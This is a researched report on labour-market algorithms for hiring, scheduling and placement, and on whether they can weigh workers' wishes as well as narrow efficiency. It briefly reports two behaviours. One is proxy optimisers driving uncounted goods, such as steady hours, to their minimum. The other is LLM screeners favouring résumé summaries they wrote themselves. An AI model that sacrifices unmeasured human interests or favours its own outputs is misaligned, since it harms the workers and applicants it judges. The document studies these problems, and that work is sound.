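# Whether labour-market AI can optimise for nuanced social preferences rather than narrow efficiency

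## What hiring, scheduling and placement algorithms maximise

Labour-market algorithms rank, match or assign workers and jobseekers. Employers use them to sort applications and draw up rotas, job boards and public employment services use them to suggest vacancies, and some governments and charities use them to decide in which town a newcomer will start looking for work. Some learn from past records, while others follow rules written by a programmer. Almost all of them search for the choice that maximises or minimises a number chosen by a person, called the objective function. It may be the wage bill or the number of hires. A system pursues narrow efficiency when its objective is a single, easily measured quantity like these and nothing else counts. The question is how far these algorithms can take into account the many other things people care about at work, such as hours they can plan around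 or a job they actually want.

These programs, usually called algorithmic management, are already common. In an OECD employer survey, 90% of US managers said their firms had adopted at least one tool that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. A study for the European Commission, reported by Euronews (2025), found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces use algorithms or AI to automate decisions managers used to make, including recruitment and scheduling. This figure is probably much lower because the studies asked different questions, since a firm can have a monitoring tool without automating any decisions.

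### Four kinds of system

Employers run applicant screening, often with a program supplied by an outside vendor. The program scores each applicant using CVs, application forms, test results and records of people the firm hired earlier. The employer then interviews those with the highest scores or rejects those below a cut-off.

Public employment services and commercial sites such as LinkedIn and Indeed run job recommenders. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) describes their common principle. The program computes a matching score from the characteristics of a job seeker and each vacancy, sorts the vacancies by score and shows the person the top few. The meaning of the score varies a lot. Some systems compare occupation, skills and location against an expert's list. Others learn from behaviour. Computer scientists working on these have mostly predicted clicks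 or applications, while economists have mostly studied hires.

Shift scheduling is also the employer's task. It covers when shifts start, how long they last, who works them and when breaks happen, according to *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* (2025). The inputs are a forecast of how many staff each hour needs, a list of employees with their contracts, and the labour rules. The output is a rota for the coming week or month.

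Placement systems assign a whole group of people to jobs or regions at once. An employer with several sites or a refugee resettlement agency might use one. The system assigns everyone using a predicted result for each pairing of person and place and the number of people each place can take. Recommenders, by contrast, usually rank vacancies for each job seeker separately, so they may send hundreds of people after the same opening and lower everyone's chances. Bied and colleagues note that preventing this requires solving a single assignment problem with a limit on how often each vacancy may appear.

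### Prediction, objective and constraints

Any of these systems has up to three parts, and arguments about them often go wrong because people mix the parts up.

*The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) describes how prediction, the part that estimates something unknown, works in hiring. The developer has past records of features $X$ (education, experience, test scores) and of an outcome $Y$, called the target variable, such as a measure of productivity. The program learns a function $g(X)$ that predicts $Y$ for new people, and the developer judges it by its average error on people whose records were not used to train it.

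The employer also needs a rule for turning predictions into hiring decisions, and that rule follows from an objective. In Kasy's version, the employer wants to maximise the total of $Y - c$ over everyone hired, where $c$ is the wage. The best rule is then to hire each applicant whose predicted productivity is at least $c$. A better learning method would make $g$ more accurate, but the employer would still have to decide whether $Y$ should measure sales in the first year or retention after three years.

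Training a model to maximise average accuracy also involves a choice about how much each person's interests count, even though it seems neutral. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out that average accuracy gives every person the same weight and treats a correct prediction as equally useful to each of them.

Constraints are conditions that every acceptable solution must meet, even if meeting them worsens the objective. In the staff-rota model of *Enhancing Genetic Algorithms with Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a variable $x_{eds}$ equals 1 if employee $e$ works shift $s$ on day $d$ and 0 if not. For each employee and day, these variables may add up to at most 1, so nobody works two shifts in a day. Other constraints set minimum and maximum hours, cap the number of consecutive shifts and fix the shortest run of days off. Among the rotas that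 meet the constraints, the program looks for the one with the smallest sum of penalties for understaffing, overstaffing and scheduling people on days they asked to have off. The size of each penalty is a weight that sets how much of one goal can be given up for a unit of another. The program can therefore override a request for a day off to reduce the total penalty, but it can't break a legal limit.

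An example with two workers and two jobs can show all three parts. Each job needs one person, and the numbers are predicted output.

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Worker 2 | 9 | 4 |

Worker 1 produces more than worker 2 in both jobs, and more in A than in B. Putting worker 1 in A and worker 2 in B yields 14 units. The opposite assignment yields 17, because worker 1 produces 2 less in B while worker 2 produces 5 more in A. A program that maximises output therefore puts worker 1 in B and worker 2 in A. If worker 1 wants A and worker 2 wants B, granting both wishes lowers output by 3 units, or about 18%.

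The employer can write the wishes into the program as a weight or as a constraint. A weight adds $w$ units to the objective for every wish granted, so the preferred assignment scores $14 + 2w$ against 17 and wins once $w$ exceeds 1.5. With a weight of 1, the rota is the same as with no weight, although the employer could truthfully say that the system takes preferences into account. A constraint that nobody works in a job they did not ask for gives 14 here, and it would give the same assignment even if that lowered the objective by 30 units instead of 3.

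A prediction error can also change the result. If the model wrongly predicts that worker 2 would produce 5 in job A, the output-maximising assignment appears to yield only 13, and the program grants both wishes by accident.

### What happens to the things nobody counted

If a retailer buys a scheduling tool to minimise labour cost per hour, the tool's objective leaves out steady incomes and work–life balance. Arora and Calegari (2026) use this case in *Inside the Black Box* to argue that such values get no protection unless somebody deliberately includes them in the problem definition. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend, call this the specification problem. They also worry that a powerful optimiser may actively sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out.

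*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the best-known formal version. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Each attribute has a minimum value, and because resources are limited, past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person cannot specify everything they want, so they give the machine a proxy, a measurable stand-in that depends on only some of the attributes. The machine then maximises the proxy.

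Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it a little without reducing the proxy, and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy does count. This would raise the proxy, so the process had not settled. In the case of a rota, if changing shifts at short notice saves a little in wages and the objective doesn't penalise it, the program will make every such change, even when the saving is tiny and the nuisance is large.

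Ending at the minimum is not always a disaster, and the second theorem gives a condition under which it is. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or bad. If that holds and some omitted attribute can fall low enough, any incomplete proxy can leave the person arbitrarily badly off. In the paper's example, the designer of a content feed cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, but counts only two of them. Whichever two the designer picks, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started.

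The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but finds the second too strong, because its condition excludes any scale of value on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and also too weak, because the harm depends on how low each good can fall. Neth's example has two goods $x$ and $y$, neither of which can go below zero, with $2^x + 2^y$ at most 20. One could read $x$ as how well a rota covers demand and $y$ as how steady the hours are. Maximising $x$ alone ends with $x$ at about 4.25 and $y$ at zero. If both goods started at 3, their total drops from 6 to about 4.25. If both started at 2, the total rises slightly from 4, so the narrow objective does better than leaving things alone.

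Neth proposes a more usable test: whether the omitted thing is above its minimum today, and whether every outcome that drove it to the minimum would be worse than today. The staff of a given shop could probably answer both questions about steady hours. The example also suggests that statutory rest periods and caps on hours limit how much a scheduling optimiser can take away, because they raise the minimum.

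The theorems assume a system that maximises its proxy as far as possible, and the four kinds of system do this to different degrees. A rota program searches a huge number of possible rotas and returns one at or near the optimum, so the assumption fits it fairly well. It fits a recommender less well, because the job seeker can ignore the suggestions.

An algorithm that counts every attribute people care about can still produce bad outcomes if it weights them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at different rates than people do. Optimising such a proxy leads to an outcome where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. But for any such outcome, even one that people value very little, some set of trade-offs leads there. In the paper's example, a restaurant's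 program counts both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet still gives up satisfaction entirely. The paper proves that such bad proxies exist, but doesn't estimate how often a careful designer would produce one.

A good proxy can also fail once somebody begins to optimise it. Goodhart's law states that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control, and Marilyn Strathern later generalised this into the familiar wording, according to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). Clicks on job adverts are a likely example. People click on jobs that interest them, but a recommender optimised for clicks will favour whatever draws clicks, including attractive jobs that the person has no chance of getting.

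In screening, an employer who shortlists half the applicants by score needs the score to be only roughly right. One who takes the top ten out of ten thousand gets a mix of good candidates and people whose scores are too high. The more selective the employer is, the more these overrated candidates may matter. According to the mathematics in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of harder selection depends on how often the gap between the proxy (here, the score) and the goal takes extreme values, compared with how often the goal itself does. If extreme gaps are common enough, selecting harder on the proxy first stops helping and then does harm.

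Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either holding constant the attributes the proxy omits or letting people revise the proxy at regular intervals. Neth objects that both remedies require measurements that were unavailable, which is why a proxy was used, and suggests the more modest policy of stopping when things are visibly getting worse. That policy suits scheduling because the employer draws up a new rota every few weeks, but somebody has to notice the deterioration and have the authority to act on it.

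### Whose objective it is

Kasy, an economist at Oxford, thinks alignment theory in this form misses most of what people fight about, because it considers only one person with one set of values and a machine that gets them wrong. Kasy starts from the premises that an AI system maximises a single measurable objective and that the people it affects have different objectives, which may conflict. It follows that nearly every automated decision creates winners and losers. Judging the result for society then requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Economists do this with a social welfare function, which ranks outcomes by combining many people's well-being. Kasy concludes that the people affected should control the system's objective democratically.

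Practical rostering has many goals. *Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (2026), which describes a system at a municipal water utility, cites a review which found that designers commonly combine these goals into one weighted sum. That sum is still one number, so the word "single" in the first premise holds, but a single objective need not be narrow, and constraints can bring in further considerations.

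The second premise is harder to avoid. In *The means of prediction and the production function of AI* (2025), Kasy mentions software that screens out applicants who seem likely to join a union. The objective of such a tool may already include everything the employer wanted, and specifying it better would not help the applicant. Similarly, the omitted-attributes result describes a mistake in the retailer's rota only if the retailer values steady hours and forgot to include them, in which case the retailer has reason to correct it.

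In a review of Kasy's book, Autor (2026), a labour economist at MIT, calls this reframing almost self-evidently correct, but adds that Kasy does not fully settle whether the argument is about AI or about concentrated corporate power in general. The doubt is fair, since managers wrote rotas to suit the firm long before they had software. But with software, someone must write the priorities down, so others could in principle read them and argue about them.

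Whether labour-market AI can serve a social value depends on three questions. The first is whether anyone can express the value mathematically, as a weighted term or a constraint. The second is whether anyone can measure it, because a program cannot act on a preference that nobody recorded or an outcome that nobody followed up. The third is whether whoever runs the system will choose it. For the two workers above, the first two questions are easy, because their wish takes one extra term and the employer can learn of it by asking. The third is open, because the workers would get what they want but the employer would lose three units of output.

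## Choosing the outcome a hiring system predicts

In hiring, choosing the objective mostly means choosing the target variable. An employer who wants a program to find good workers has to tell it which earlier applicants turned out well, and can judge that from records of who got an interview, who passed it, whom a manager rated highly, or who stayed. Körtner and Bonoli (2021), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services*, note that the recorded outcome "implies the objective of the algorithm". A program that learns to predict interviews will find people who get interviews, even if the employer wanted people who do the job well.

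### What each outcome rewards

Recruiters' past decisions are the easiest outcome to train a hiring system to predict, because every applicant has one. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied a Fortune 500 company whose recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the résumé alone. Its records for 2016 and 2017 contain 48,719 decisions about whether to interview an applicant, but only 2,617 interviews. A model that imitates these decisions scores applicants higher if they resemble people recruiters chose to interview, but it doesn't measure whether the recruiters were right.

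Comparing the model's scores with a later outcome reveals the fault. Li and colleagues built a model of the recruiters' choices that imitated them fairly well, ranking a randomly chosen interviewee above a randomly chosen rejected applicant 77% of the time. But among the people who got an interview, those with higher scores were no more likely to be hired and, if anything, were slightly less likely.

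Some developers try to predict hiring instead, but count everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure. A good applicant whom a recruiter wrongly turned down is then recorded as a bad one, so the system still learns from recruiters' decisions. Li and colleagues cite research showing that both methods tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

Amazon's abandoned résumé tool is the best-known example of learning from a firm's past. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The program learned to mark down résumés that included the word "women's", such as one from the captain of a women's crew team. Amazon's engineers neutralised particular words, but the pattern ran through the whole record and they could not rule out other words having the same effect, and the company gave up the project. An audit of a different screening model,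 which Li and colleagues also mention, found that the two things it favoured most were the name Jared and having played lacrosse at high school.

Recruiters' clicks are a newer version of the same target. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a talent-search system that raised its click-through conversion rate by 17% in a nine-day online test. This result is evidence of how recruiters used the system, but not of how well the people they found did at work.

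Interviewers spend time with the candidate, so interview passes and job offers contain more information than a glance at a résumé. But they reflect the firm's own criteria, including any prejudices the interviewers have, and don't measure anything that happens once the job starts. If the label is "hired" rather than "offered", an excellent applicant who turned the firm down for a better job counts as a failure. The employer may well want that, since interviews take up expensive staff time and 90% of them at this company did not lead to a hire.

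Performance ratings are closer to what most employers care about, but they are still a manager's opinion. Li and colleagues cite a study in which managers wrongly judged women to have less potential than men. An employer could check ratings for bias by comparing them with a measure managers do not decide, such as sales, if the job has one. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the company's training data had a rating, which is too few to build an accurate model.

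Retention doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but people may stay in a job because they have no alternative, or leave because the rota changes every week. A retailer whose unpredictable shifts drive staff away could train a model on retention and end up selecting people who cannot afford to quit. Departures that cluster by shop or manager more than by type of worker would be a sign of this. Retention also takes time to observe, which tempts firms to measure it over short periods. One recruitment company discussed below counts a hire as a success if the person starts the job and is still there after a month.

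Predicting the same outcome can help jobseekers in one system and harm them in another. Public employment services often predict which jobseekers will stay unemployed for a long time, usually 12 months, though Körtner and Bonoli report cut-offs from 6 to 26 months. Discrimination by employers lengthens unemployment, so an accurate model will give higher risk scores to people who face it. If a service offers help to people with high scores, the help goes to people who need it, but an employer who used those scores to screen applicants would reject the same people.

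### Outcomes exist only for the people somebody let in

All these targets except the recruiters' own decisions have what statisticians call the selective labels problem. A firm learns how an interview went only if it held one, and how someone performs only if it hired them. The company Li and colleagues studied hired 0.6% of applicants.

Suppose that 50 theatre graduates apply and recruiters interview five. If those five are typical, the model's estimate for theatre graduates will be right on average but imprecise. If the recruiters picked the best five using something that isn't in the data, the model will overestimate the other 45. If they interviewed none, the model has no outcomes for theatre graduates and will probably keep ranking them low, so the firm never finds out how they would have done. Missing outcomes also make it hard to test a new program on old records, because many of the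 people it would have chosen have none.

Li and colleagues dealt with this in three ways. The simplest was to look only at interviewed applicants and compare how often the firm hired the program's favourites and the recruiters' favourites. They also reweighted the records, so that an interviewee whom the program would pick, but who had only a 5% chance of getting past the recruiters, counted as 20 similar people. This works if the records contain everything relevant that the recruiters knew, which is plausible because the recruiters never met applicants and saw mostly the same online form as the program.

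The last method relied on the company's random assignment of applicants to screeners. A screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more people than one at the 25th, so some applicants got an interview only because they drew a lenient screener. Their results show what happens when the firm interviews people it was unsure about. The random assignment also tests the reweighting. If strict screeners could see hidden weaknesses, the people they passed should have been hired more often than those passed by lenient screeners, but they were not.

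### Paying for information: "Hiring as Exploration"

Li and colleagues argue that a firm that hires repeatedly should value what it learns from each interview as well as the hire itself. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, by analogy with a gambler deciding whether to keep playing the slot machine that has paid best so far or try one they know less about.

An ordinary predictive program scores an applicant with features $X$ by $\hat{E}[Y \mid X]$, the estimated chance that the firm would hire them after an interview. The paper's alternative, an upper-confidence-bound rule, adds a bonus for uncertainty:

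$$\text{score}(X) = \hat{E}[Y \mid X] + \alpha B(X), \qquad B(X) = \sqrt{(X - \bar{X})' V^{-1} (X - \bar{X})}$$

Here $\bar{X}$ is the average applicant and $V$ measures how much the features vary in the training data. The bonus $B$ is large for someone who differs from the average in ways the firm has rarely seen. $\alpha$ sets how much weight the firm gives to learning, and Li and colleagues chose 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% confidence interval.

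Suppose one applicant has a familiar background, a predicted chance of 12% and a bonus term of 0.01, and another has an unusual background, a predicted chance of 10% and a bonus term of 0.04. The predictive program picks the first. The exploring program adds about twice the bonus term to each predicted chance, which gives scores of about 0.14 and 0.18, and picks the second. With a single feature, the bonus shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparable cases, so four times as many cases halve it. If people with unusual backgrounds do badly in interviews, the exploring program stops choosing them.

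The data cover 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. Both programs learned from the interviews of 2016 and 2017, then chose among the later applicants, updating after every 100. Each had to pick the same number of people as the recruiters had. About 13% of applicants in the later period were Black or Hispanic.

| How the firm chooses interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Estimated share hired |
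|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiters | 9% | 10% |
| Prediction only | 4% | 32% |
| Prediction plus uncertainty bonus | 24% | 27% |
| The same, without data on race, ethnicity or sex | 14% | Slightly below 27% |
| Prediction only, with quotas | 19% | About 10% |

Both programs also chose a higher share of women (41% for the predictive program and 38% for the exploring one) than the recruiters did (34%). The other two methods of handling missing outcomes support the main result. Among actual interviewees, the firm hired 5–7% of those whom only the recruiters' model favoured and 17–19% of those whom only the predictive program favoured. Among applicants who got an interview through a lenient screener, those with high exploring scores were more likely to get the job than those with low ones (8.5% against 6.3%), and also more likely to be Black or Hispanic. Applicants with high predictive scores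 were also more likely to be hired, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic.

Li and colleagues conclude that a firm need not trade quality for diversity. The comparison with the company's recruiters, who did worse on both, supports this convincingly. The comparison between the two programs supports it less clearly, because the predictive program's hire rate was five points higher. However, the estimates are noisy, and the two rates were about equal by the end of the 16 months.

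The quota program had to match the make-up of the pool within each batch of 100 applicants, which meant taking about one Black or Hispanic person per batch, however strong or weak that batch was. Li and colleagues blame this rigidity for the low hire rate, but something else, perhaps noise in the reweighting, must have contributed. Over 80% of the people the program chose were White or Asian, and if the firm had hired them at the usual 32%, the overall rate would have been at least about 26%. The figure is therefore not a good guide to how much quotas in general lower hire rates.

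The greater diversity was also a by-product. The bonus rewards any rare combination of features, so in a different pool it might go to White applicants with unusual careers. The bonus fades as the firm learns, so the gains would last only if the people it brings in do well. They seem to have done so here, because the share of Black and Hispanic picks did not fall over the period. No company has yet reported using the rule live in this setting. The programs also still predicted whether applicants would be hired, and the evidence on later performance is very thin. Among about 200 workers with recorded ratings or promotions, the programs' scores mostly had a weak positive correlation with success, while the recruiters' scores had a negative one.

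Even a program that explores treats each applicant's ability as fixed. Hu (2018), in *Justice Beyond Utility in Artificial Intelligence*, objects that people decide how much to invest in education partly based on their prospects. In Hu's model, members of a group with a poor reputation among employers face higher costs of becoming qualified, so fewer do, and the reputation persists. This can continue indefinitely even when employers predict accurately and treat equally qualified people alike. Hu proves that a temporary intervention in hiring can move the model to a state where groups do equally well and, under fairly weak conditions, nobody is worse off. The result is theoretical, but it points to a limitation of all four targets, which can't record how qualified an applicant would have become if employers had behaved differently.

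### The case against leaving it to people

Li and colleagues' data on recruiters offer a good argument for using algorithms. An applicant's chance of getting an interview depended heavily on which screener they happened to get, and stricter screeners were no better at choosing. Time pressure may be part of the reason. In a study that Li and colleagues cite, software engineering recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé.

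*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarises much broader evidence of bias from experiments in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in a sign of identity. More than 140 such studies in 30 countries show widespread racial and ethnic discrimination that has changed little over time. In one study with over 83,000 applications to large US firms, distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points.

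These findings support replacing quick, unstructured reviews with a more consistent method. They don't show that any particular program is better, and the evidence on hire rates comes from a single employer whose recruiters were easy to outperform.

### Language models that nobody trained to hire

A company that gives résumés to a general-purpose language model does not choose a target variable. The developer trained the model to predict text and then to give answers people approve of, not to predict hiring outcomes. Which résumés it rates highly depends on that training and on the wording of the employer's request. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many small companies and public agencies use such models this way, but say reliable figures are hard to get.

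Castleman and colleagues tested whether the models can at least recognise the better-qualified applicant. They took 186 real job descriptions and wrote a résumé for each that met every requirement. They then made stronger versions by adding some of the preferred qualifications and weaker ones by removing required ones, so each of these pairs had a clearly better résumé. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, chose correctly in 96% of cases, but many models fell below 95%, and the models did worse when the two résumés were similar. When the two résumés showed equal qualifications, the models often chose one, though the right response was to pick neither.

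A 4% error rate is less impressive than it sounds, because real applicants rarely differ so neatly. One might have more experience and the other a better degree, and the test provides no way to weigh these against each other. It also relies on the job advert being accurate about what the job needs.

Studies of bias have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers ask the models different questions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points, about the size of the human gap. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and most of those tested for sex bias favoured women. Gao and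 colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to remove bias overshot at first and then became better calibrated.

Keita and colleagues asked for a salary estimate instead. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups, and gave them to five models acting either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert. In both roles, all five models gave average estimates that were between 1% and 2.8% higher for the male versions. Part of this gap came from adjectives, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When the adjectives were identical, male names and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the expert. An employer who checked only the yes-or-no decision could conclude that a model favours women and then use it to set lower pay for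 them.

Applicants use language models too, and *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models favour their own résumé summaries over ones people wrote. The study took 2,245 résumés that people wrote before such tools became common and had various models rewrite the opening summary from the rest of the document. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After adjusting for the quality of the writing, the larger models were 67–82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summary than the human one. At 82 points, a model chose its own about 91% of the time. Three of the models chose their own version even when human readers thought the person's was better. Preferences between one model's text and another's were weaker and less consistent.

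Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations, with ten résumés competing for four interviews. Applicants who had used the employer's model were 23–60% more likely to get an interview than equally qualified people who wrote their own summary, with the largest advantage in fields like sales and accounting. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text lowered GPT-4o's preference for its own text from 82% to 61% and Llama 3.3's from 79% to 30%. Letting two small models outvote the large one lowered these rates further, to 30% and 23%. This may not be a good solution, since very small models could be choosing almost at random and diluting good judgements along with bad ones. The models all date from around 2024, so the exact numbers are probably out of date, but Xu and colleagues expect the pattern to last as long as applicants and employers use the same tools.

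The next step is for an applicant's AI agent to deal directly with the employer's. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compares such an exchange with a single decision by one model, and finds that the exchange changes which applicants get through more than it changes how many do. The applicants were invented and had no later outcomes, so the study can't show whether the new selection was better.

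### Letting AI ask the questions

The best field evidence on generative AI in hiring concerns interviews. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a company that recruits for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications for 48 postings and randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent followed the same guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters then reviewed each applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whom to hire.

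In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, against 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Among people who had accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to start. Multiplying 1.12 by 1.06 gives about 1.19, close to the 18% increase in starts, so roughly two thirds of that increase came from extra offers and a third from more people starting after they had accepted.

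Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected more useful information. It covered the required topics slightly more often (42% of interviews against 39%), and its interviews had more of the features associated with offers in human-led interviews. Recruiters also gave applicants higher interview scores after AI interviews, mostly because scores shifted from low to medium. The extra hires did not drop out sooner, which one would expect them to do if recruiters had only become more lenient, though a month is a short test. The revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) adds that the hired workers were no less productive, and attributes the gain to the AI reducing the variation in how recruiters ask questions.

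When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average. Satisfaction was similar in both groups, and reports of sex discrimination were less common with the AI (3.3% against 6%). However, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7% of interviews had technical problems. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

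Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* summarises the trial as showing that AI agents detect hiring-relevant signals better than people do. That slightly overstates the result, because the AI gathered the information and people judged it. The trial is evidence that AI can collect better information for hiring decisions, but it did not change the employer's target. Some employers also automate the judging. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews in which applicants submit answers online for an algorithm to assess, without speaking to anyone.

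An AI interview can also create a selection problem. In *Better Together* (2025), researchers advertised four real jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview, but only 1,108 completed it. The firm learns nothing more about the other three quarters. The applicants who finished may have wanted the job more, so their later success would partly reflect motivation.

### When many employers use one model

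Inconsistency among recruiters helps applicants in one way, because someone misjudged by one employer can try the next. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 30% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all ten reject the same person is about six in a million. If all ten switch to one model that wrongly rejects only 20% of good applicants, one good applicant in five is rejected everywhere. Real recruiters share many prejudices, so the true difference is smaller, but the shared model still leaves more good applicants rejected by every employer.

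Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that employers can be worse off too, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than their own staff. In an invented example, two employers, in random order, each hire one of the same three applicants, only one of whom is excellent. A screening program ranks that person first 70% of the time, second 5% and last 25%. Last place is more likely than second because the program's mistakes, when it makes them, are large. A recruiter picks the excellent applicant 50% of the time when choosing from three people and 60% when choosing from two.

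If both employers use the program, one of them hires the excellent applicant whenever the program ranks that person in its top two, which happens 75% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the chance is 80%, because the first employer finds the person 50% of the time and the second, which evaluates the remaining applicants independently, adds another 30%. Yet neither employer has a reason to give up the program. Against a rival that uses it, an employer has a 37.5% chance of hiring the excellent applicant with the program and 34% without it. The program's advantage is larger against a rival that uses recruiters.

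It is hard to say how close the labour market is to this situation. Li and colleagues cite a report that 60% of Fortune 100 firms used a single hiring-analytics company, HireVue, in 2023. Workday, which is defending a discrimination suit over its screening software, supplies nearly all of the Fortune 500, according to Gao and colleagues. These figures overstate the problem, because two clients of one vendor may still run different models trained on different data.

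Different general-purpose language models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies. An applicant misjudged by one model might therefore fare little better with a model from another supplier.

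Employers can reduce the damage by taking their rivals into account. Xu and colleagues cite Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), who find that firms can increase the total number of hires by choosing strategically whom to interview instead of all pursuing the same people. Training a model on the firm's own outcomes should also make its mistakes less like everyone else's, but few employers have enough data. Even the Fortune 500 company had performance ratings for only 296 of its past applicants.

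## Finding out what workers want

Firms keep records of whom they hired and how long people stayed, but rarely of which shifts their staff would have preferred. Managers often just remember this information. Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021), in *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, interviewed three fast-food managers, who kept track of it with a note on a phone, a handwritten file, and conversations and emails. One worker in the study complained that he repeatedly got shifts on days he had told his manager he couldn't work.

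The main ways of turning such wishes into data differ in what they ask of the worker and in what they lose.

| Method | What the worker does | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form or rating | Marks shifts as wanted or unwanted, or spreads points over topics | A list of wishes, sometimes with weights | Anything the form doesn't ask about |
| Ranking | Puts tasks or shifts in order | An order | How much better the first is than the second |
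| Pairwise comparison | Chooses between two schedules, many times | A weight for each feature | Wishes that depend on each other, unless the model allows for them |
| Choice experiment with pay | Chooses between two jobs with different wages | A price for each feature and its spread | Each person's own price, if they answer only once |
| Ordinary language | Explains what they want | Text that a person or model must interpret | How strong a wish is compared with other people's |

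### Forms, points and old rosters

*The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (2025) describes a Japanese hospital where each request lists a nurse, a date and a shift, and marks the shift as desired or undesired. Such requests are quick to fill in and easy for a program to use, but they don't show whether a nurse wants the time off for a wedding or to sleep in. Head nurses know some of these reasons without having written them down, and the developers used feedback to add rules that their first model lacked.

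IFOW's *Can worker preferences be encoded in algorithmic management tools?* (2024), by the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, describes a prototype from the Technical University of Munich. Workers state their preferences in several categories, such as whether they want tasks that involve travel, and then divide points among the categories to show how much each matters to them. Unruh warns that such a form does little for someone who cares about their shift pattern if it covers only tasks.

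Another approach is to infer the rules from old rosters instead of asking workers. The program in *A study on constraint extraction and exception exclusion in care worker scheduling* (2025) finds patterns such as a day off after a night shift, or at most three day shifts in a row. This saves time, but old rosters record what managers decided and staff accepted, which may not be what staff wanted.

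In US service work, there is a large difference between the schedules people have and the ones they want. Farkas (2025), in *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability in Hourly Work*, used the scheduling records of nearly a million employees of small restaurants and shops to follow people who changed employer. The unpredictability of their hours depended mostly on the business, and workers' preferences seemed to explain little of it. In a survey that Farkas cites, 66% of service workers wanted a more stable schedule. A program that inferred preferences from these rosters would learn employers' scheduling habits instead of workers' wishes. Inferring what jobseekers want from their clicks carries a similar risk.

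### Ranking tasks and comparing schedules

Lee and colleagues built a web tool that combines ranking with pairwise comparison and tested it with 25 shift workers who earned an average of $14.07 an hour. Eleven of them worked in fast food.

The workers ranked their tasks after answering nine questions about each, such as how stressful it was and how much social contact it involved. Of the eighteen who worked as cashiers at least some of the time, six liked cashiering best and five liked it least, so a tool that gave everyone the average rating would be wrong about most of them.

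For schedules, workers first rated the importance of features such as total hours, preferred shifts and working only on weekdays. The tool then showed them pairs of hypothetical schedules, about 28 pairs on average, and fitted a weight to each feature. In a model of this kind, the chance that someone picks schedule A over schedule B is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_A - U_B)}},$$

where $U$ is the sum of the weights of the features that a schedule has. If A has a feature with weight 1 and B has one with weight 0.5, the model expects the worker to choose A about 62% of the time.

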